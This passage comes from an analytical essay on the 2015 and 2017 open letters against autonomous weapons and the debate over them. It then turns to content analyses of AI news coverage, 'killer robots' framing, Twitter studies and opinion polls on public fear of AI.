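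The weapons letter was Russell's idea, according to a story by the American radio network NPR that GBH (2015) carried. He and Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales, presented it on 28 July at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) in Buenos Aires.

The 2015 letter, which the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2015) reprinted, covered weapons such as armed quadcopters that search for and kill people who fit a description, but not cruise missiles or drones whose targets humans choose. Its signatories thought armies could field autonomous weapons "within years, not decades", and that if any major power pressed ahead, the others would almost inevitably follow. Because these weapons, unlike nuclear ones, need no rare materials, the signatories expected them to become cheap and common, "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". They expected the weapons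 to reach the black market eventually, and terrorists, dictators and warlords to use them for assassination and ethnic cleansing.

Human Rights Watch had worried mainly that autonomous weapons would fail to distinguish soldiers from civilians. The July letter focused more on the danger of weapons that could accurately select their victims, which *Slaughterbots* dramatised two years later.

The 2015 letter described autonomous weapons as a possible third revolution in warfare, after gunpowder and nuclear arms. It noted that chemists and biologists had supported the treaties against chemical and biological weapons, and that physicists had supported those against blinding lasers and nuclear weapons in space. Its signatories wrote that AI researchers did not want others to "tarnish their field" by building such weapons and provoke a public backlash that would deprive society of the benefits of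 AI. Russell told NPR that the idea of robots tracking and killing people was "repulsive" and could turn the public against robots in general. The signatories were warning the public partly to protect AI's reputation, the same concern that had led some researchers to resent Hawking's warnings.

The signatories called for "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". The word "offensive" exempts defensive systems such as the Phalanx guns on naval ships, and "beyond meaningful human control" exempts weapons that a person supervises closely enough, though the drafters did not specify how closely.

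Tegmark (2015), in *Open letter on AI weapons*, gave a new count a day after the launch, and others published later ones.

| Date | AI and robotics researchers | Others | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 July 2015 | over 1,000 | nearly 1,000 | Robohub |
| 29 July 2015 | over 1,700 | over 11,000 | Tegmark |
| Undated | 2,981 | 17,190 | Campaign to Stop Killer Robots |
| 2018 | over 3,700 | over 20,000 | Ganascia and colleagues |

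The institute's page now shows 34,378 signatures. More than 1,000 researchers had signed before the public knew of the letter, so they were not responding to its popularity. Within a day, the share of researchers among the signers fell from about half to about one in seven. Musk had asked people on Twitter to sign, and his fame probably drew some of the new signers, but the table can't show how many.

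### Objections to the weapons letter

Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, who had dismissed Hawking's warning in 2014, examined the letter almost line by line with two colleagues. They objected that "autonomous" can describe a machine that reacts to a set signal, one that recognises a stored signature, or one that searches an area for a target. They also objected that the drafters used "autonomous weapon" and "AI weapon" interchangeably. They doubted that software could soon tell fighters without uniforms from civilians, and expected such difficulties to delay the feared weapons, "perhaps indefinitely".

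They were right about the vocabulary. Their forecast now looks less accurate, since activists have reported drones in a few conflicts that can strike independently. They also made a serious mistake in describing American policy as a ten-year moratorium on autonomous and even semi-autonomous weapons, because Directive 3000.09 banned neither.

Ganascia and colleagues also saw a tension within the arms-race argument, asking how warlords would come to own these weapons if only major powers could afford to develop them. The drafters could answer that software is expensive to write but cheap to copy, and the three critics conceded that others might replicate some weapons more easily once the technology existed. Their historical point is harder to answer. Chemists built the poison gases of the First World War, and the demand for a ban came from public horror at the results. The drafters had written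 only that chemists supported the treaties, which is compatible with this history but omits the chemists' role in creating the weapons.

Jai Galliott, a robotics researcher who had once supported the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, called the letter "misguided and perhaps even reckless" in *Why we should welcome 'killer robots', not ban them* (Galliott, 2015). Walsh answered him in The Conversation. Galliott had argued that no robot can really kill without human intervention, and Walsh replied that the South Korean sentry gun has an automatic mode. Galliott had also argued that such weapons already exist, giving the Phalanx as an example. Walsh replied that the Phalanx is defensive and that the letter concerns only offensive weapons. But a gun that guards a border is arguably defensive too, so the ban might not cover Walsh's own best example of a machine that kills people by itself.

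Verification is probably the most difficult practical problem with a ban. Ryan Gariepy, whose company Clearpath Robotics was the first to call for one, told IEEE Spectrum (*Industry Urges United Nations to Ban Lethal Autonomous Weapons*) that he had not found any feature that both makes a weapon fully autonomous and is easy for an outsider to audit. He suggested building weapons so that investigators could trace who had authorised an attack. Walsh wrote in The Conversation that a few lines of code could turn a self-driving car into a weapon, but that a treaty would create enough stigma to stop ordinary armies from using autonomous weapons and manufacturers from selling them, as had happened with blinding lasers. Terrorists would then have to make their own. But armies may have found blinding lasers easier to give up, since they had other ways of doing the same job.

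Some critics thought a ban would lead to more deaths. Georgia Tech (2015) reported that Ronald Arkin, who had long argued that such weapons could spare civilians, called a ban premature. Evan Ackerman, quoted in Gizmodo's *Why the Argument Against a Ban on Autonomous Killer Robots Falls Flat*, also thought that nobody could stop armed robots from arriving. Ganascia and colleagues opposed the letter but did not accept Arkin's case, because nobody knows how to express proportionality as a rule that a program can follow.

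The letter acknowledges that machines could spare the soldiers of the side that owns them, but argues that this would make it easier to go to war. It does not address Arkin's claim about civilians. Even if he is right about careful armies, a weapon accurate enough to spare bystanders would also suit an assassin, so his claim does not answer the drafters' fear of warlords and terrorists. Choosing between the two positions would require an estimate of how far the weapons would spread with and without a treaty, which neither side offered.

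### August 2017: founders write to the UN

Walsh was also a main organiser of the 2017 letter, which he released at the IJCAI conference in Melbourne. Founders of AI and robotics companies in 26 countries signed it, 116 in all, and Walsh wanted their signatures to show that industry shared the researchers' concern. *Leaders of Top Robotics and AI Companies Call for Ban* (Conn, 2017) put the number of companies at nearly 100. Many of the companies were small, and some of the founders were academics who had signed the earlier letter. Russell signed this time as vice-president of Bayesian Logic, and Geoffrey Hinton as founder of DNNresearch.

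The founders addressed the CCW, whose new expert group was due to meet that day, but the UN had cancelled the meeting because a few states had not paid their contributions. In the Future of Life Institute's *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017), the founders ask governments to work hard at preventing an arms race and to "find a way to protect us all from these dangers". The word "ban" does not appear in the letter. It comes from the University of New South Wales's press release, and the institute used it in its own headline. Fortune (2017) noted that the letter was "more circumspect" than the release. Walsh and Gariepy wanted a ban, but not all 116 founders necessarily did.

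In the press release, Walsh credited the 2015 letter with helping to move the issue up the UN's agenda and start formal talks. Government experts had already met twice when the letter appeared. The letter may have encouraged states to set up the formal group in December 2016, but Walsh offered no evidence that it did.

### Two worries under the same names

The January and July letters had the same host, and Tegmark handled enquiries about both. The press release for the July letter named 19 AI and robotics researchers, 11 of whom also appear among the prominent signatories of the January letter, as do Hawking, Musk, Wozniak and Tallinn. At the Buenos Aires conference, Russell gave a talk called "Killer robots, the end of humanity, and all that". The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots had reported the January letter and Musk's gift on its website, although neither was mainly about weapons.

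The letters' arguments have little in common, but a newspaper reader could easily have taken them for a single warning. NPR reported that the July letter restated, more forcefully, the concerns of "a similar letter in January", and the headline of WBUR's *Killer Robots Could Destroy Humanity (So Let's Stop That From Happening, OK?)* (2015) presented a letter about an arms race as one about extinction.

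| | Loss of control | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|
| What the machine must be able to do | Outdo people at most mental tasks | Find and hit a target |
| How the harm comes about | The machine pursues a goal that people got wrong | People use the machine to kill |
| When | Unknown, perhaps decades away | Within years |
| Proposed remedy | Research | A treaty |

People can accept the argument about weapons without believing that superintelligence is possible. Walsh told IEEE Spectrum that in the short term he worried "more about stupid AI than smart AI", and Gariepy contrasted autonomous weapons with kinds of AI that were still science fiction. Etzioni did not expect computers to form their own goals, but he signed the July letter. People who fear superhuman machines need not support a ban on weapons either. By Walsh's account, Galliott thought that sentient robots were the real worry,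 but he welcomed armed robots.

Both arguments involve the rivalry that Vinge described in 1993. If that rivalry is likely to produce an arms race in quadcopters, there is some reason to expect a similar race for more general AI. But rivalry also complicates the case for a ban, because stronger pressure from rivals makes a treaty more necessary but less likely to hold.

In 2014 Hawking and Musk had talked mostly about losing control of AI. When they endorsed a ban on autonomous weapons in July 2015, Human Rights Watch had been calling for one for nearly three years and diplomats were already discussing it. Hawking and Musk brought the campaign a larger audience, and some of those people must have come to it thinking of superintelligence.

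### Later letters

In 2015 the founders of the AI laboratory DeepMind signed a request for research along with people who feared what such laboratories might build. According to Magzter's *To Fear AI, or Not, That Is the Question*, Anthony Aguirre of the institute remembered the mood in Puerto Rico as collegial because giant companies were not yet competing with one another. The institute later asked companies to give something up. In March 2023 it called for the six-month pause, and Musk and Wozniak signed again. Struckman and Kupiec counted over 50,000 signatures within two months, though the institute's page later showed 31,810. Albergotti (2023) wrote in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact* that six months later companies had only sped up their adoption of AI. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, signed the extinction statement of May 2023 (Meyer, 2023, *Sam Altman has signed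 a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*), but it did not require his company to do anything. In October 2025 the institute demanded a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it, and 134,015 people have signed.

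## What the press did with the story

Most people who knew about the open letters or the warnings from Hawking and Musk had heard of them through the news. In the theory of social amplification, this makes the press an amplification station, probably the largest in this case. Researchers have studied the coverage through content analysis, in which they collect articles, label them by fixed rules and count the labels. By their counts, the coverage was much less alarmist than its best-known headlines.

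### Thirty years of the New York Times

Fast and Horvitz collected every article that the New York Times published between January 1986 and May 2016, more than 3 million in all. They kept only the paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", about 8,000 in total, and paid online workers to label them. They chose paragraphs because the subject of a single sentence is often unclear, and workers tend to miss relevant passages in long articles. Three workers read each paragraph, at 15 cents a time, and rated how closely it concerned AI and how optimistic it was about AI's future. The workers also marked any specific hopes and fears it expressed, such as better healthcare, lost jobs, military uses or loss of control.

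Fast and Horvitz discarded paragraphs that had little to do with AI and grouped the rest by article. They divided the number of AI articles each year by the newspaper's total output that year, so that an increase in output would not be mistaken for growing interest in AI.

Coverage fell at the start of the AI winter in 1987, reached its lowest level in 1995, and began to climb steeply in late 2009. Fast and Horvitz reported in a post about the study that by 2016, AI's share of all articles was more than four times its 2009 level. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the thirty years. Both kinds multiplied after 2009, so the newspaper printed many more pessimistic articles about AI without becoming more pessimistic on balance. Someone who remembered only the pessimistic articles could easily have thought that they were coming to dominate the coverage.

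The share of AI articles that mentioned loss of control more than tripled between the 1980s and the mid-2010s, and worries about jobs and ethics also took up more of the coverage. In their post, Fast and Horvitz listed military applications as another growing concern but gave no figure.

However, the newspaper had long connected AI with weapons. Fast and Horvitz looked for subject keywords that appeared unusually often on articles about AI. The keywords for 1986–89, when President Reagan was planning a missile shield, included "space weapons". Those for 2000–04 included "drones" and "military vehicles", and those for 2010–15 included "driverless vehicles" and "doomsday".

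### What one vote does to a trend

The workers found only 231 mentions of loss of control in thirty years, fewer than eight a year on average. With so few mentions, the rule for accepting a worker's label matters. To choose a rule, Fast and Horvitz checked every paragraph that at least one of its three workers had tagged as military. The table applies the error rates they found to 100 such paragraphs.

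| Votes required | Paragraphs kept | Correct | Correct ones lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 100 | 81 | 0 |
| Two | 48 | 48 | 33 |
| Three | 15 | 15 | 66 |

They accepted a label if a single worker had given it, because a stricter rule would have discarded too many correct ones. As a result, about one in five military labels is wrong. They checked accuracy only for the military label, so the error rate for loss of control might be higher or lower. The check also could not find military paragraphs that all three workers had missed.

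Labelling mistakes do not necessarily create a false trend. If the true share of articles mentioning a fear rose from 1 to 5 per cent, and mistaken labels added one percentage point throughout, the measured share would rise from 2 to 6 per cent, making a fivefold increase look like a threefold one.

But the error may have grown over time, because an article counted as expressing a fear if just one worker had tagged one of its paragraphs. If, for illustration, workers wrongly tagged 2 per cent of paragraphs, an article with one paragraph about AI would have a 2 per cent chance of being miscounted, and an article with ten would have an 18 per cent chance. If reporters began writing about AI at greater length, fear would seem to spread even if they were no more worried than before. For this reason, the study is better evidence that talk of losing control increased than that it tripled.

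Fast and Horvitz also checked whether the trend was limited to the New York Times. They used the labelled paragraphs from the newspaper to train a program to recognise fear of losing control, and ran it on every Reddit post from 2010 to 2015 that mentioned "artificial intelligence". In a test on 100 posts, about 80 per cent of those the program flagged did express this fear. The share of posts expressing this fear rose much as it had in the New York Times. This makes it less likely that a few editors produced the trend, but the evidence is not fully independent, because Reddit users read and share newspaper articles and the program was trained on New York Times text.

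### Whether coverage rose before the warnings

The increase began in late 2009, three years before Human Rights Watch called for a ban on autonomous weapons and more than four years before Hawking's article, so neither can have started it. Fast and Horvitz called the cause unclear, but noted that the increase followed the revival of neural networks and the front-page story about the Asilomar meeting, which Horvitz had convened. One story could hardly have sustained seven years of growth, so better technology is the more plausible explanation.

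More articles about AI did not necessarily mean more fear, though. Fast and Horvitz dated the growth in talk of losing control only to "recent years", so the warnings of 2014 may have contributed to it. One of their examples of growing ethical concern is a passage explaining what led "people like Mr. Musk and Mr. Hawking to worry".

Other researchers have found that most of the growth came later. Chuan, Tsai and Cho (2019), in *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers*, searched five newspapers from January 2009 to September 2018 for the phrase "artificial intelligence" and found 2,485 articles. They read a random sample of 399, drawn in proportion to each year's output. That works out to 8 articles from 2013, 10 from 2014, 24 from 2015, 67 from 2016 and 123 from 2017. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) reviewed the research in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on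 AI* and also concluded that reporting rose sharply around 2014–16, in some studies by orders of magnitude.

These findings are compatible, because coverage that starts near zero can grow for years before it amounts to many articles. They weaken any claim that the famous warnings did not affect the amount of coverage, since most of the decade's articles appeared after the warnings. But in the same years companies also invested heavily in AI, and in March 2016 a DeepMind program beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go. Business was the leading topic in Chuan and colleagues' sample in every year from 2012 to 2018 except 2015, when science and technology led. If Hawking and Musk had been the main reason for the growth, a larger share of the new coverage would probably have been about danger.

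### Cheerful articles and vague dangers

Many AI researchers blamed the public's fear of their work on the press and its frequent references to *The Terminator*. Garvey and Maskal tested whether coverage was negative by using software to score the language of news from 1956 to 2018. They found that most of it was positive, according to *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (Xian, Li and colleagues, 2024). Rana, Roemer and colleagues found a similar pattern in Germany. In *Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), they rated about 86 per cent of 2,240 articles from two national newspapers and a regional one as positive.

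Sentiment analysis software generally scores an article by its words. "The brilliant robot won a swift victory" contains cheerful words, but a reader might find it alarming. Fast and Horvitz wanted to measure optimism about AI's future, which ordinary scoring of positive and negative language does not capture, so they used human readers. These readers still agreed only 70 per cent of the time on whether a text was optimistic or pessimistic. The choice of method can also change the result for the same newspaper. Rana and colleagues rated about 13 per cent of articles in the tabloid *Bild* as negative, while an earlier German study had found none.

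Chuan and colleagues asked their coders a narrower question, whether an article mentioned any benefit or any risk. They found that 53 per cent mentioned a benefit and 48 per cent a risk. The most common risks were the technology's own shortcomings, job losses and threats to privacy. Only 34 of the 399 articles had a threat from AI as their main topic. When newspapers mentioned a threat to human existence or a technology running out of control, they were less specific about it than about misuse or lost jobs. An article could report Hawking's fear that AI might end the human race without explaining how that might happen.

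The answer also depends on which outlets researchers study. Nguyen and Hekman found that coverage became more critical over time in the *New York Times*, the *Guardian* and the technology publications *Wired* and *Gizmodo*. *Partisan Media Sentiment Toward Artificial Intelligence* compares 7,840 articles and finds more aversion to AI in liberal-leaning outlets than in conservative-leaning ones. The liberal-leaning outlets were also more concerned that AI would magnify social biases, which is a different fear from losing control of AI.

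The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* reports that people in the technology industry have complained of relentlessly negative coverage obsessed with "killer robots". The article finds some support in research for its own view that journalists are often not critical enough. Both complaints can be fair, because a few frightening stories may stay in the memory while far more articles repeat what companies say about their products.

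### "Killer robots" among other frames

*Contending Frames* (Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues, 2021), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, counted how often American news sources used four frames for AI. A frame is the angle from which a text presents its subject. The researchers searched 7.9 million articles, found 125,567 from 2012 to 2020 that mentioned AI, and checked those for words typical of each frame.

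| Frame | What AI means in it | Articles, 2012–20 | Articles, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | A race between countries or companies | 1,702 | 728 |
| World without work | Machines that replace workers | 688 | 301 |
| Economic gold rush | Great new wealth | 670 | 337 |
| Killer robots | Weapons that choose their own targets | 480 | 96 |

The killer-robots frame appeared in about 0.4 per cent of the AI articles. Its share peaked in 2015, when it was almost as common as the competition frame, and by 2020 it was the rarest of the four frames. Newspapers were still covering the subject, and a fifth of the 480 articles that used the frame came from 2020 alone. But they were publishing far more about AI by then, and most of the additional articles were about other things.

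Imbrie and colleagues linked the 2015 peak to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which sought a lot of publicity that year. Hawking and Musk also endorsed an open letter on autonomous weapons in 2015, and articles with this frame mentioned Musk more than anyone else. Yearly totals can't separate the campaign's effect from Musk's.

The search terms make Musk's prominence harder to interpret. They included "existential risk" and "threat to humanity" as well as "autonomous weapons" and "killer robots", so an article about superintelligence could count as one about killer robots even if it had nothing to do with weapons. Some of the articles that mentioned Musk may have been about his fear that humans would lose control of AI.

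The search also missed articles. Imbrie and colleagues read 250 articles in which it had found no frame and judged that six of them (2.4 per cent) did contain one. At the same rate, the search would have missed nearly 3,000 articles in all, almost as many as the 3,207 it found. This estimate is rough because it comes from only six articles. Still, the search's counts are more useful for comparing frames and years than as totals.

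The mix of sources explains much of the difference between this study and the others. About 43 per cent of the AI articles came from three services that distribute press releases, PR Newswire, PRWeb and Business Wire, and companies announcing new software have little reason to mention killer robots. The New York Times supplied about 3 per cent of the AI articles but 121 of the 480 with the killer-robots frame, and it used this frame more often than any of the three services. Several of the largest content analyses, including those by Fast and Horvitz and by Chuan and colleagues, rely mainly or entirely on the New York Times, so they probably overstate how often Americans read about armed machines, though perhaps not how often politicians and other journalists did.

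### Whom reporters quoted

Nearly two thirds of the articles in Chuan and colleagues' sample cited someone from business, and 29 per cent cited a scientist. The coders had a separate category for celebrities, but it is a poor guide to the influence of prominent figures, because a coder could reasonably have put Musk under business and Hawking under science.

The press paid little attention to the campaigners who had made autonomous weapons a public issue. In articles with the killer-robots frame, AI companies made up about 32 per cent of the organisations mentioned, US government bodies 25 per cent, and non-governmental organisations less than 5 per cent, according to Imbrie and colleagues. Google was mentioned most often. Some articles surely named companies because their founders had signed a letter against the weapons, but readers would have had trouble telling that human rights groups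 had begun the campaign.

Reporters relied on a small number of AI specialists. Brennen and colleagues studied thirty years of American and British coverage and found that the ten most-cited AI scholars took up 70 per cent of the space given to such experts. Ryazanov and colleagues, who summarise this study, add that reporters favoured experts from industry over academics and that only 6 per cent of the experts were women. Galanos had complained that AI experts were largely absent from the public debate, and Brennen and colleagues' result suggests that this was true of all but a few.

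A few reporters also wrote much of the coverage. Cade Metz, who described Musk's dinner with Mark Zuckerberg, wrote more than 200 of the 3,098 articles in Nguyen and Hekman's sample. One journalist's interest in a quarrel between famous men could therefore affect what many readers thought the subject was about.

### What headlines did to the letters

The open letter of January 2015 asked for research and did not mention catastrophe. CNET, a technology website, presented it as an effort to protect humanity from machines, and BBC News as a promise to rein in AI research. Popular Science complained that neither story quoted anyone who had helped to write the letter. Both stories used earlier remarks by Musk and Hawking as background. Viktoriya Krakovna, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, was alarmed that reporters had focused on superintelligence, when the institute had wanted to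 show that AI researchers were responsible.

Reporters had some excuse for mentioning superintelligence, because the attached research list included it and Musk soon announced his $10 million gift while talking about the possible end of civilisation. But they had no excuse for claiming that researchers wanted to restrain their own field. They filled out their coverage of a dull letter with old quotations, and so presented a request that sceptics and worriers both supported as another warning from Hawking and Musk. Readers could then mistake those quotations for new evidence that experts were afraid.

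Coverage of the August 2017 letter was less accurate. BetaNews' *Elon Musk and other tech leaders form The Campaign to Stop Killer* reported that Musk and the heads of more than a hundred companies had "joined forces to form" the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Non-governmental organisations had launched that campaign more than four years earlier. BetaNews had licensed the article from another site, ITProPortal, which shows how easily such a mistake can spread. Readers who relied on it would conclude that famous entrepreneurs had created the movement against autonomous weapons, when they had joined it late.

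Business Insider's headline about the same letter described the world's top AI companies as "pleading for a ban on killer robots", which exaggerated both the companies' standing and what the founders had asked for. Scholars have made mistakes about the letter too. Rana and colleagues name Hawking as one of the experts behind a 2017 letter to the United Nations, but it came from a group of company founders that did not include him. He had supported the two letters of 2015.

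Musk objected to some of the coverage. In 2017 he told *Fortune* that he was not calling for an end to AI development, and dismissed reports that he was as "straw man, hyperbole things". *From Skynet to Siri* (Obozintsev, 2018) quotes this reply alongside another *Fortune* headline saying that readers should be as scared of AI as Musk was. His complaint was accurate about what he had proposed, but he had himself compared AI to a demon.

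Frightening articles may not make their readers more afraid. Obozintsev gave 176 American students different versions of a newspaper article about software that recognises emotions. Some versions stressed its benefits, some its dangers, some both, and some neither. None measurably changed how worried the students were or how safe they thought AI was, though students who read about both benefits and dangers reported somewhat more hope and enthusiasm. A single article about a fairly harmless product is a weak test of the effect of years of coverage. Asked what came to mind when they heard about AI, most students in every group described a threat to humanity, an idea they had evidently held before reading the article.

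### The Terminator and other machines

Obozintsev analysed 64 news items about AI from three newspapers and CNN, published between 2007 and 2017. Two thirds presented AI as social progress, one third presented it as a possible runaway danger, and some did both. Nine mentioned fictional machines. References to *The Terminator* usually appeared in items about autonomous weapons, while items about computers that talk or think like people were more likely to mention HAL, the computer that kills its crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The sample is very small, and the two coders may have agreed mostly by chance about which items presented AI as a runaway danger.

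In Imbrie and colleagues' much larger collection, the word "terminator" appeared in 71 of the 480 articles with the killer-robots frame, or about one in seven. They had left the word out of their search terms because it brought up too many irrelevant articles. Both studies counted words rather than pictures, and an article can carry a photograph of a metal skeleton without naming the film. BetaNews illustrated its report on the founders' letter with a robot skull.

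*Visuals of AI in the military domain* (Nadibaidze, 2024) describes the usual pictures of military AI as white or metallic humanoids that hold guns, march in ranks or press nuclear buttons, often with red eyes. Some outlets print such a picture with a caption saying that killer robots do not look like this. Campaigners and officials use the same imagery. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots has a friendly robot mascot called David Wreckham, and participants arriving at an international conference on autonomous weapons in Vienna in April 2024 saw a cut-out of a metallic robot. Nadibaidze also finds science fiction in American official documents and speeches. General Selva's phrase "Terminator conundrum" is a good example.

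Pictures of humanoid robots suggest that autonomous weapons belong to the future, although armies already use some. Stuart Russell has made the same objection. The pictures also suggest that machines will turn on their makers, when the immediate question is which weapons people choose to build and how they use them. Photographs of real aircraft can mislead too. Many articles on autonomous weapons show the Reaper, an American drone whose crew picks its targets. Nadibaidze notes that many outlets have since replaced the humanoids with pictures of soldiers, drones and computer screens.

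Several films about dangerous machines came out around the time of the warnings. *Transcendence*, which prompted Hawking's article, opened in April 2014. *Ex Machina* and *Avengers: Age of Ultron* followed in 2015, as did a fifth *Terminator* film in July, the month of the weapons letter. Reviews of such films may have raised the counts of fearful articles, because Fast and Horvitz searched the whole newspaper, including its arts pages, and gave Skynet and *Ex Machina* as examples of losing control. A worker could correctly tag a review of *Ex Machina* as expressing that fear even if the reviewer had no opinion about real AI.

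Some commentators argued that concern about autonomous weapons came from science fiction. The writer Joshua Foust blamed *The Terminator*, *Battlestar Galactica* and *The Matrix* for teaching Americans that independent machines would be humanity's downfall. Charli Carpenter disputed this in 2013 on Duck of Minerva. She pointed out that American films and television are also full of lethal robots whom audiences love, such as R2-D2 in *Star Wars* and Lieutenant Commander Data in *Star Trek*. In the second *Terminator* film, a reprogrammed Terminator protects people and sacrifices itself for them. Since fiction offers both kinds of robot, she argued, it can't explain why people brought up the murderous kind when they discussed real weapons. She suspected that they were already uneasy about machines that decide to kill.

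Carpenter's readers reasonably objected that the good robots often exist to fight bad ones, and that Data has an evil twin, so an audience may still conclude that building such machines is a mistake. Frightening characters may also be easier to remember than friendly ones. Her examples show that science fiction has no single message about robots, but they don't show that it has no effect on audiences.

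The dates support her more than the list of films does. *The Terminator* came out in 1984, nearly thirty years before the campaign. Fast and Horvitz found that the keyword "science fiction" was most strongly associated with AI articles in the early 1990s, when the New York Times was publishing little about AI. If films alone could cause public concern, it should have arrived much sooner. More plausibly, films supplied ready-made images for a concern that had other causes.

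### Coverage since ChatGPT

Press interest in AI seemed to be fading by the end of the 2010s, before OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Nguyen and Hekman found that coverage in the four outlets they studied declined after 2018, and Rana and colleagues found that German coverage peaked in 2019.

Ryazanov and colleagues compared AI coverage on 18 of the most visited English-language news sites in the six months before the release and the six months after it. The number of articles they collected rose from 132 a month to 842. They found the articles through Google searches, which may favour recent pages and so exaggerate the increase, but the increase is far too large for that to explain all of it.

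The share of articles with language about danger, crime or weapons also rose, from 38 to 45 per cent, and words of warning became about three times as common in sentences about AI. Two readers examined 400 sentences that contained language of danger. AI was the source of the danger in about a third of the sentences from before the release and about two thirds of those from after it. In most of the other sentences from before the release, AI was neutral or helped to prevent harm.

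Much of the change came from mentions of fraud, exam cheating and other abuses that anyone with a chatbot could now attempt. Sentences about broad or unspecified threats from AI also roughly doubled as a share of the sample. The Future of Life Institute's March 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development fell in the second period and may account for some of the warnings. Unlike in 2014, though, reporters and their readers could try the technology themselves.

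Coverage in the wider press remained fairly positive, at least by automated measures. Xian and colleagues scored the tone of 24,827 articles about chatbots and similar systems, published by 703 outlets between January 2018 and November 2023, and found them mostly neutral to positive. Articles on business were the most positive, while those on regulation and security were neutral to negative. PR Newswire and Business Wire were again among the largest sources, so part of the positive tone came from companies describing their own products.

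Samuel, Khanna and colleagues (2025) started from the view that public fear of AI is out of proportion to what AI can do, and searched nearly 70,000 headlines about AI for alarmist language. Their count can show how often editors use frightening words, but not whether the fear is disproportionate, because that depends on how dangerous AI is.

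## Whether the public became more afraid of AI

Newspapers published far more about AI in the years after 2014, but hearing more about a danger doesn't necessarily make people fear it. Polls are a better measure of people's attitudes than online posts, which show what has caught their attention. The warnings from Hawking and Musk probably changed what people said about AI on Twitter, but it is much harder to tell whether they made the public more afraid, because pollsters had seldom asked about AI beforehand.

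### What people posted about AI

Neri and Cozman applied the theory of social amplification to Twitter posts about AI from 2007 to 2018. They found that when users linked AI with risk, they mostly had existential risk in mind, and that this link became common after the fourth quarter of 2014. In that quarter, Musk compared developing AI to summoning a demon, and Hawking told the BBC that AI could end the human race.

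Neri and Cozman concluded that public statements by experts, rather than actual disasters, had changed how people saw the risk of AI. There had been hardly any AI disasters, so they were never a serious alternative explanation. The dates suggest that the experts were Hawking and Musk, who were AI experts only in a loose sense. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe et al., 2025) cites Neri and Cozman for the view that experts can make people more aware of a threat through public statements.

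Better technology and wider press coverage are more serious rival explanations, and dates alone cannot rule them out. Neri and Cozman acknowledged that they would need a network analysis to show how the message spread. Tracing posts from one account to the next might show whether users were repeating Hawking's words, passing on news stories or talking about a film. It is also unclear how many users were afraid, since someone who posted Musk's remark about the demon to mock it was still linking AI with catastrophe.

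News databases suggest a later date. English-language news articles on AI and existential risk became much more common from about 2017, according to a count in a University of Nottingham (2023) blog post, which listed advances in machine learning and growing ethical concern as the probable reasons. But "existential risk" was a specialist's phrase, and reporters may have described the same fear in other words before then.

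Twitter users were fairly positive about AI overall. In *Tweeting AI*, Manikonda and Kambhampati (2018) analysed more than two million posts by over 40,000 users and found that they were more positive than Twitter posts usually are. They also found that lay users were more positive than experts.

However, their lay users were not typical members of the public. For a preliminary version of the paper, Manikonda and Kambhampati (2017) collected posts from February 2017 that carried one of four hashtags, including #machinelearning and #bigdata. The most common occupations among these users were manager, entrepreneur and consultant. Many of them probably had an interest in making AI sound attractive.

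The comparison with experts is also shaky. Manikonda and Kambhampati used software that counts emotional words. In the preliminary version, experts scored higher than other users for both positive emotion (3.25 versus 0.82) and negative emotion (0.60 versus 0.25). The experts' positive score was more than five times their negative one, compared with about three times for other users, so experts were more positive by that measure.

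The two Twitter studies are compatible. Neri and Cozman examined which dangers people meant when they connected AI with risk, while Manikonda and Kambhampati measured the mood of posts about AI in general. People can post cheerfully about AI most of the time and still think of extinction when someone mentions its dangers. But posts from a single month in 2017 can't show whether the mood had changed since 2014.

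### Why single polls disagree

In March 2016, Business Insider's *Over a third of people think AI poses a threat to humanity* reported on a YouGov survey for the British Science Association, in which 36 per cent of people saw the rise of AI as a threat to humanity's long-term survival. YouGov also asked Britons that year to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction, and only 5 per cent chose robots or AI, according to YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023).

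The first question was about AI alone, so people could agree that it posed a threat without comparing it with other dangers, which the second question required. YouGov asked Americans the same kind of comparative question in August 2025, and the choices included nuclear war, climate change, a pandemic and an asteroid. A person could think that AI threatens humanity and still put three of these ahead of it. In 2016, a newspaper could have reported either that a third of the public feared AI or that almost nobody did, depending on the question it cited.

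Other pollsters also asked about AI around this time. CBS News' *60 Minutes/Vanity Fair poll* (2016) introduced its April questions on AI by mentioning smart machines "costing millions of people their jobs and livelihoods". Inquirer's *Artificial intelligence sparks hope, fear shows US poll* described a Gallup survey in which 79 per cent of Americans said that AI had so far had a positive effect on their own lives, while 73 per cent predicted that it would eliminate more jobs than it created in the economy as a whole.

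Allan Dafoe and Baobao Zhang ran a detailed survey of the American public in 2018. In *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019), they reported that more Americans supported developing AI than opposed it. Support was greater among people who were wealthy, educated, male or experienced with technology. An overwhelming majority thought that AI and robots should be carefully managed. This is weak evidence of fear, since most people would probably say the same about aircraft or medicines.

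Zhang and Dafoe also asked how likely it was that people would build high-level machine intelligence within 10, 20 and 50 years. *High-level machine intelligence*, from the Center for the Governance of AI, shows that they first had to explain the term, as machines that can do almost every economically relevant task better than the median human, so many respondents were probably forecasting something they had just heard of. In Britain, Cave and Coughlan's *Scary Robots* found that only 42 per cent of people could give a plausible definition of AI. With opinions this unsettled, answers probably depend a good deal on the wording of the question.

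### European attitudes to robots

Surveys that repeat the same questions are more useful for measuring change. The best series from these years is about robots and comes from the Eurobarometer, surveys that the European Union commissions in its member states. Gnambs and Appel's *Are robots becoming unpopular?* compares answers from face-to-face interviews with 80,396 people in 27 countries, conducted in March 2012, December 2014 and March 2017.

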